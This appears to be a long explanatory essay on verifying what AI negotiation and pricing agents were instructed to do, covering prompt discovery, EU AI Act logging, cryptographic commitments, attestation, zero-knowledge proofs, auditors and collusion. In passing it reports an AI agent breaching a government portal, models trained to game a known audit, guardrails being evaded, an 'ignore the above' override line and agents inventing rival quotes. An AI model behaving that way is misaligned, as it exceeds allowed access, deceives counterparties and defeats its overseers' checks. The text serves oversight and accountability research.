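A private plaintiff relies on discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant evidence from the other. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil Co.*, an environmental case in Connecticut, the two sides disagreed about whether discovery includes the prompts someone gave to an AI system. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) describes the decision of 18 May 2026.

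The foundation's expert, Naomi Oreskes, had used AI tools to pick out documents for closer reading from those that Shell had handed over. Shell and its co-defendants asked for her prompts, and the foundation objected on three grounds:

1. Prompts fall outside discovery altogether. The judge held that the prompts were part of the expert's method, which the other side may examine.
2. The parties had agreed not to demand an expert's notes and drafts, and prompts are notes. The judge held that such an agreement has to be very clear to block relevant evidence, and this one didn't mention AI.
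3. Oreskes had used only "search terms", which the foundation had already produced. The judge didn't accept this, because her research assistant had referred to prompts in an earlier declaration.

The decision concerns an expert witness, who has to explain her methods to the court. It doesn't settle whether a company must hand over the instructions it gives to a pricing or bargaining agent. One magistrate judge made the ruling, and other courts don't have to follow it.

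Arnold & Porter find that courts' treatment of prompts depends mostly on who wrote them, for what purpose and under what terms of service. They expect courts to protect most prompts that lawyers write for a case. When someone writes prompts without a lawyer, protection depends partly on whether the AI service keeps the prompts confidential.

By that reasoning, the kettle shop would have trouble withholding its agent's instructions, because the owner wrote them to buy kettles, not to prepare for a lawsuit. If her lawyer wrote them, she might claim privilege, but privilege generally protects legal advice, not routine business instructions. A court could still limit who sees them, since a supplier that learns the $22 ceiling in one dispute could use it in the next negotiation.

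The foundation's third objection is the most relevant to unequal monitoring. Courts normally accept a party's good-faith statement that it has nothing more to produce. Shell got further only because someone on the other side had accidentally used the word "prompt". A supplier that has seen only emails may not know whether the shop's agent had a separate memory file, a second set of instructions or a draft that a filter blocked, and it would have no evidence to challenge the shop's answer.

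Cost is another obstacle. The false statement about the $18 limit cost the supplier at most $1,600, which pays for four hours of a lawyer's time at $400 an hour. A single deceived supplier will usually find another customer instead of suing. Antitrust plaintiffs are better placed, because they can recover their legal fees and three times their losses, and customers can sue as a group. If 50,000 people each paid $4 too much for a kettle, they lost $200,000 in total and can claim $600,000.

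### The European Union's logging rules

Records may not exist, so the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The provider (roughly, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The provider must also give its logs to an authority that makes a reasoned request.

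Article 74 of the Act also gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce it, full access to the documentation and to the data sets the provider used for training and testing, as far as their tasks require. To get the source code, an authority has to show that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and that tests and audits based on the other material have been exhausted or have proved insufficient. Leaving source code until last makes sense for protecting trade secrets, and it may not matter much for AI agents, whose source code reveals less than their instructions and logs.

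Companies don't have to follow the logging rules yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026, amended the Act just over a week before many of its duties were due to apply. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) give the new timetable:

| Date | What applies |
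|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2026 | Deadline for countries to set up market surveillance authorities; most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Logging and other duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for high-risk systems built into products such as medical devices |

So the authorities were due to be in place 16 months before the first high-risk systems have to keep the logs.

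These duties would not apply to most pricing and bargaining agents, even after 2027. The National Law Review notes that the stand-alone systems that count as high-risk include those used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The list also covers the pricing of life and health insurance for individuals, but not the pricing of goods such as kettles. The shop's agent comes under the transparency rules, so a person dealing with it should normally learn that it is an AI, but the rules don't entitle that person to know what the shop told it.

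The six-month minimum is also short. If the supplier deals with the shop weekly, a shop that keeps logs for only that long will have records of just the last 26 dealings. The Act requires logs of events that help to identify risks and monitor how the system works. These may not include every version of the instructions, so a log could comply with the Act and still lack the version on which a claim of bad faith depends.

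According to the European Commission's *Article 74*, a summary of these powers, market surveillance authorities must report every year to the Commission and national competition authorities anything they find that may be relevant to competition law. An official who examines an insurer's pricing system for discrimination and finds signs of collusion would therefore have to report them. But annual reporting is slow, and the official would see only systems that the Act covers. For other systems, European competition authorities have their own powers to demand records and search offices, which usually require some initial suspicion.

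### When the operator decides what to disclose

An affected party can go months without knowing that it has anything to ask about. Information Age reported in November 2026, in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

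A national government has investigators, courts and the power to pass laws, but none of these helped while it didn't know there was anything to investigate. The portal may well have kept records of the visit, but a record of unusual traffic doesn't show whose agent caused it or what the agent was trying to do. OpenAI was far better placed to answer both questions.

A duty to report incidents would deal with this more directly than a right to inspect records. The AI Act imposes one on providers of high-risk systems, who normally have 15 days to tell the authorities about a serious incident. Such a duty works best for harm that the operator recognises as harm, and the shop will not see a false statement that saves it $1,600 as an incident.

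Companies sometimes give outsiders access voluntarily. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (its models pursuing aims it didn't intend) was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

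METR couldn't confidently rule out misalignment, and called the report "far from adequate" for that purpose. It also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. METR's reviewers were specialists and the company cooperated with them, so a competition official working from printed logs should expect at least as much trouble. But the official's question is narrower, because finding out whether a shop ordered its agent to match a rival's price is much easier than establishing what a model would do in untested situations.

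During the review, METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the published report. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But companies can refuse to give this kind of voluntary access, and a shop whose log contains an instruction to stall its supplier has a strong reason to refuse.

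## Ways to prove what an agent was told without publishing it

An honest shop has the opposite problem. It never told its agent to stall and wants the kettle supplier to believe this, but the instructions that prove it also contain the $22 ceiling. The supplier can't demand to see them. The shop therefore needs evidence about its instructions that it can share without revealing them.

### Committing to a text

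The cheapest tool is a hash commitment. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and changing one comma in the text produces a completely different code. The shop could use one like this:

1. On Monday the owner finishes the agent's instructions, m, and her software picks a long random number, r.
2. The software computes the code c = H(r, m), where H is the hash function, and the shop emails c to the supplier.
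3. The agent negotiates for three weeks without reaching a deal, and the supplier complains.
4. The shop gives m and r to an arbitrator, who computes H(r, m). If the result equals c, this is the text the shop had on Monday.
5. The arbitrator reads the text and tells the supplier whether it contains an order to stall, without mentioning the $22.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) says that a commitment c to a text m must be hiding, so that c reveals nothing about m, and binding, so that nobody can feasibly find a second text that fits the same c.

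The random number r makes the commitment hiding. Suppose the supplier knows the shop's standard wording and lacks only the ceiling, which could be any of about 800 amounts between $14 and $22. Without r, a laptop could hash all 800 versions in less than a second and find the match. If r has 128 random bits, the supplier would have to try up to 3.4 × 10³⁸ values of r for each version, which would take about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion tries a second.

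*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes a commitment as evidence that a record existed in a particular form by a particular time and hasn't changed since. It doesn't prove that the agent ran on that record alone. The shop could commit to a courteous text and run its agent on a different one. It could also use the committed text and add "don't sign before Christmas" to the agent's memory. If it posts its codes on a public website, it could post ten for ten different texts and later open whichever suits it. The supplier can prevent this last trick by insisting on a single code before the first offer.

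If the owner edits the instructions during the talks, she has to send a new code. The supplier then learns that the instructions changed on Tuesday, but not how, and can ask whether the shop still wants 400 kettles. But nobody reads the text until there is a dispute, so the shop doesn't gain the bargaining power that visible instructions can bring.

### Signed logs

The same method can protect a whole log. The software computes a code for each entry from the entry's text and the previous entry's code, so a change to entry 40 alters every later code. Only two of the approaches Nian and colleagues surveyed offered any protection of this kind.

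A shop that holds the whole chain could rewrite entry 40 and recompute everything after it. To prevent this, someone else needs a recent code, which the agent could print at the foot of each email. An arbitrator could then check the log against the supplier's copies of the emails. This would expose an email missing from the log, but not an instruction that was never logged.

A digital signature shows who vouches for a record, so it is worth little if the signer is the suspect. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) rejects signed receipts because the company that serves the model might cheat. In the kettle dispute, the suspect is the shop. The developer hosts the model and receives the instructions with every request, so it could sign a receipt stating that this email came from this model and from a prompt with the code c. That would cost very little and would fill the largest gap in a bare commitment.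 But the supplier would have to trust the developer, which may not want to give evidence against the shop because the shop is its customer.

Amazon's hosted Bedrock service leaves logging of model calls off by default, according to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a blog post by the company noze.

### Attestation from secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a computer, designed so that even the person who runs the machine can't alter the program inside. The hardware can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program ran. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used one to prove that an agent's messages had passed through a guardrail, a public program that checks them:

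1. The deployer loads the public program into the sealed area, and the hardware records the program's hash.
2. The deployer loads its private agent, including the instructions.
3. The program runs the agent on an incoming message. The hardware signs a document that contains the program's hash and a hash of the message and reply.
4. The recipient checks the signature, computes both hashes independently and compares them with the document.

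Jin and colleagues altered the guardrail, the document or the reply in 210 trials, and the check caught every change.

For the kettle supplier, the public program could be written to start only if the hash of the agent's instructions equals c. The attestation would then show that the agent used the committed text. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a signature that ties together the system prompt, the private inputs, the model and the output. *KNOX* (2026) attests every step of an agent's run, including the policy that limits its actions, so nobody can substitute a looser policy later.

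The shop still controls what else the agent reads. A line in the stock database such as "supplier unreliable, do not sign" works as an instruction, regardless of the prompt. The attestation therefore has to cover memory and tool responses too, and the arbitrator has to read them.

The supplier also has to trust the hardware maker. Song says this includes trusting the chip maker's keys, its firmware and its resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing. As noze reports, NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the guarantee on its H100 chip. This matters more if the shop owns the machine than if it rents one in a distant data centre. In the test by Jin and colleagues, the model ran on an outside service, so the attestation covered the software around the model but not the model's computation.

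### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement might be that a committed model, given committed instructions and a series of emails, produced a particular reply. The supplier would have to trust only the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, not a chip maker.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced a reply. It is far faster than an earlier system cited in *DiFR* (2025), which took about 44 minutes per token on a model with 7 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on a model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each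 token.

A proof may not cover the whole reply. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that FlashProve accepts a truncated reply as a valid shorter one. If the shop's email lost its last line, "subject to the owner's approval", the proof would still pass. His own system, Sable, covers the whole reply, including where it stops. But Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights. He recommends Sable for auditors and for models with public weights.

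Song's design comes closest to what the supplier needs, because it also proves that the model used a committed hidden prompt. He has in mind prompts added by the company that serves the model, so the developer would have to commit the shop's instructions on its behalf. Every proof checks the prompt in full, but only a random sample of the computation and the generated tokens. If a share σ of the tokens is wrong and the proof samples k of them, the chance of catching the problem is:

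1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

With Song's default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Small changes are a particular problem in a negotiation. If someone changed "$18" to "$19" in a 100-token email by replacing one token, a proof that samples 105 tokens would catch the change about 65% of the time. They could keep generating proofs until one missed it, which would take about three attempts. Song says his system isn't guaranteed to catch such small changes. Lowering the tolerated share of replaced tokens from 50% to 10% still wouldn't guarantee it, and each proof would take about 6.6 times as much work.

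Zero-knowledge proofs of simpler facts don't involve the model. If the bank really has cut the shop's credit, the shop could prove that its committed ceiling is no higher than $18 without revealing the exact figure. However, *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) warns that such a proof concerns only the committed number and doesn't show where it came from. The shop could commit to $18 and tell its agent $22. The paper proposes combining the proof with an attestation of the program that supplied the number.

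### What verification costs

| Tool | What the test covered | Added time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Signed log (Nian and colleagues) | A check and a signed record for each tool call | 8.3 milliseconds per call |
| Attestation (Jin and colleagues) | An agent that used an outside model | Replies 25% to 38% slower, plus 0.1 seconds per attestation; server $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104 |
| Proof without zero knowledge (Solberg) | 4,096 tokens on a 32-billion-parameter model | 41 to 50 times the normal computing time; 6.4 cents |
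| Zero-knowledge proof of the model (Pogorelec) | 1,024-token requests on a 400-billion-parameter model | 72 to 94 times the normal computing per processor; 17 seconds to check |
| Zero-knowledge proof designed to cover hidden prompts (Song) | A 0.6-billion-parameter model | 450 seconds on one processor |

The server for attestation costs 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one, but the difference is only about $131 a month. At Solberg's price, proving all 24 model calls in a typical session would cost about $1.54, if each call fits into 4,096 tokens. Both sums are small compared with a $7,200 kettle order. A proof from Solberg's system is about 135 MB, which is large for an email attachment, but the shop could wait and produce one only if an email is disputed.

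Solberg's system would also require the shop to use a version of the model that works in whole numbers. This version's first choice of next token matches the ordinary model's at only 86% of positions. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much faster alternative, in which the server commits to a run and then opens the values along a path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds on a model for which zkLLM, an older zero-knowledge system, took 388 seconds to produce a proof. But opening the path also reveals some of the model's weights, which a developer may want to keep secret.

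### An auditor who reads everything

The supplier can't use any of these proofs to establish whether the shop meant to make a deal, because a computer can't check good faith the way it checks a price ceiling. Someone has to read the instructions and judge whether the shop was acting in good faith.

The shop could commit to each paragraph of the agent's instructions separately and show the supplier only the harmless ones. But a hidden paragraph could contain "ignore the above". An auditor can instead read the whole text and certify that it contains no order to stall, while the supplier sees only the certificate. The supplier then has to trust the auditor's competence and independence.

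Auditors can also test the agent, but a shop that knows the tests in advance can prepare for them. Luck and colleagues trained models on data designed around a known audit. One model passed the audit with more than 99% accuracy, then scored below 30% on new examples of the same kind. They found that six of nine published certification schemes were at least partly vulnerable. They propose that the company commit to its model before independent test data is chosen. Likewise, the owner should commit to her prompt before the auditor writes any test negotiations. At the 13 cents a call estimated earlier, 150 test negotiations would cost about $470 plus the auditor's time.

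A second AI model could do some of the reading. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* places a monitor model in the sealed environment to judge whether an output leaks private information. The shop and the supplier could similarly agree on a model that reads the instructions and reports only whether they forbid a deal. However, the shop could privately try different wordings on the same model until one passed. Jin and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer can similarly study a public guardrail and learn how to get around it. The content guardrail in their tests also caught only 54% of unsafe material.

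Some auditors certify practices they haven't checked. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often without doing the checks it claimed to do. The paper cites evidence from 2009 that websites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than websites without it.

### Identifiers and certified delegation

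A certificate is useful only if the supplier can tell which agent it belongs to. Chan and colleagues propose agent IDs, which each identify one running copy of an agent and can carry its certificates. They also propose identity binding, which links the agent to a person or company. An intermediary could hold the name and release it only when someone needs it, for example to sue.

With these in place, the kettle supplier could:

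- refuse to quote a price to an agent without an ID
- find out who is responsible if the agent breaks a promise
- check which tools the agent can use and how much it may do without human approval
- keep a record of its conduct under the shop's name and compare it with other suppliers' records

A certificate goes out of date as soon as the owner edits the prompt. It could include the code c, so that any change to the instructions would invalidate it. Thieves can steal IDs, and attackers can use them to find and target a particular agent. IDs also don't help much until most suppliers recognise them.

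An agent may also need to prove its authority. Suppose it promises to buy another 400 kettles in December. With the method in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026), it could show that the owner had authorised the order, without disclosing the other limits she set. According to the paper, this proves nothing about the agent's internal reasoning. The supplier would know that the agent was allowed to place the order, but not that the shop would pay for it.

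*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) considers agents that work inside their users' accounts on a platform. Suppose the supplier sells through an online marketplace, where the shop's agent logs in to the shop's account. Shops will invest less in using agents if the marketplace can ban any of them, but if it has to admit them all, some will cause harm that their owners don't pay for. Zhang and Xu propose certified delegation, under which the marketplace can't refuse an agent just for being automated if it meets standards such as explicit authorisation, auditability and the user's right to revoke access. The marketplace can still refuse agents that don't meet the standards. The paper's simulations are only illustrative, but the scheme gives shops a practical reason to seek certification.

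### From instructions to conduct

An agent with innocent instructions may still make up a quote from a rival or keep prices high. Proof of those instructions would help the owner defend herself against an accusation of fraud, but it wouldn't show that her agent is safe to deal with.

Verified instructions are more useful as the starting point for a test, because an auditor who knows which prompt and model the shop used can run the agent through 200 negotiations and count the invented quotes. This gives an outsider much of the deployer's advantage, as long as the developer keeps the model available and the shop provides the memory and tool responses. Without the proof, the auditor might be testing a different agent from the one that wrote to the supplier.

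### Regulators, suppliers and rivals

A competition authority can enforce the law more easily if it can read a shop's pricing rule, but prices may rise if a rival can read it too. Suppose the shop and its rival each sell ten kettles a day at $40. Each kettle costs them $20, so both sellers make $200 a day. If the rival cuts its price to $36 and the shop doesn't respond, the rival sells 15 kettles and makes $240. If the shop matches the cut, each seller sells 11 and makes $176.

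Now suppose the shop publishes an instruction to match any price cut within the hour. The rival can see that a cut would soon reduce its profit from $200 to $176, so it keeps its price at $40, and the two owners don't need to speak to each other. If the rule were secret, the rival might try the cut, and customers would benefit.

The tools in this section could make the problem worse. Two shops with attested agents could prove to each other that neither will price below $40, without having to trust each other's word. The exchange of proofs would probably be strong evidence of an agreement, but an authority could use it only if it found out about the exchange.

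Different outsiders therefore need different information. The supplier needs to know whom the agent represents and whether it may make a deal, but isn't entitled to know the ceiling. The authority needs the pricing rule and the log. Rivals should see none of this. One solution is to show everything to an auditor or regulator and give everyone else only a verdict, much as the monitor in the RealPage case reports to the Justice Department but not to tenants.

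Under this arrangement, the supplier can't check the auditor's verdict, and if the shop pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. An auditor that works for several kettle shops would also learn all their pricing rules and could pass information between them, as shared pricing software might. An authority could reduce these risks by choosing the auditor and forbidding it to work for competing shops.

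### Who would pay

Jin and colleagues expect honest developers to adopt verification voluntarily where buyers have little trust, because the extra business could outweigh the cost. Economists have a stronger version of this argument, called unravelling, in which almost everyone ends up disclosing because buyers take silence as a bad sign.

Suppose a supplier deals with five shops. Dishonesty by their agents costs it between nothing and $400 a deal, depending on the shop. Each shop knows its own figure, but the supplier knows only the range. It therefore adds the average, $200, to every quote. Shop A, which costs it nothing, can save $200 by proving this. Once A has done so, the average among the silent shops rises to $250, and shop B has a reason to follow:

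| Shop | Expected loss to the supplier | What the supplier adds if the shop stays silent | What the shop saves by proving its figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $200 | $200 |
| B | $100 | $250 | $150 |
| C | $200 | $300 | $100 |
| D | $300 | $350 | $50 |
| E | $400 | $400 | $0 |

If a proof costs $20 a deal, every shop except E pays for one, and the supplier can assume the worst of any shop that doesn't provide one. If it costs $120, only A and B pay for one, and the supplier adds $300 to its quotes for the other three, so C is charged more because D and E are dishonest.

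The argument assumes that the supplier knows every shop could provide a proof. Many honest shops can't, because their developer doesn't offer one or they have never heard of the idea, so the supplier can infer very little from a shop's silence. The argument also assumes that a dishonest shop can't get the same certificate as an honest one. If an auditor certifies anyone who pays, the least trustworthy shops have the most to gain from buying a certificate, which may be what happened with TRUSTe.

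A large supplier could start this by requiring a commitment or an attestation before it quotes a price. The developer is probably best placed to supply the evidence, because it could build signed receipts into its service once and spread the cost over thousands of shops. But it will do that only if enough of its customers want others to believe their agents.

This pressure is mostly missing for collusion. A supplier can charge more when a company won't show what its agent was told, but a customer who wants a kettle can only compare prices, and will find $40 at both shops. Neither shop gains much by proving that its agent isn't colluding, and if they are colluding, both lose by revealing it. Verifying pricing agents will therefore probably depend on a law or a court order.
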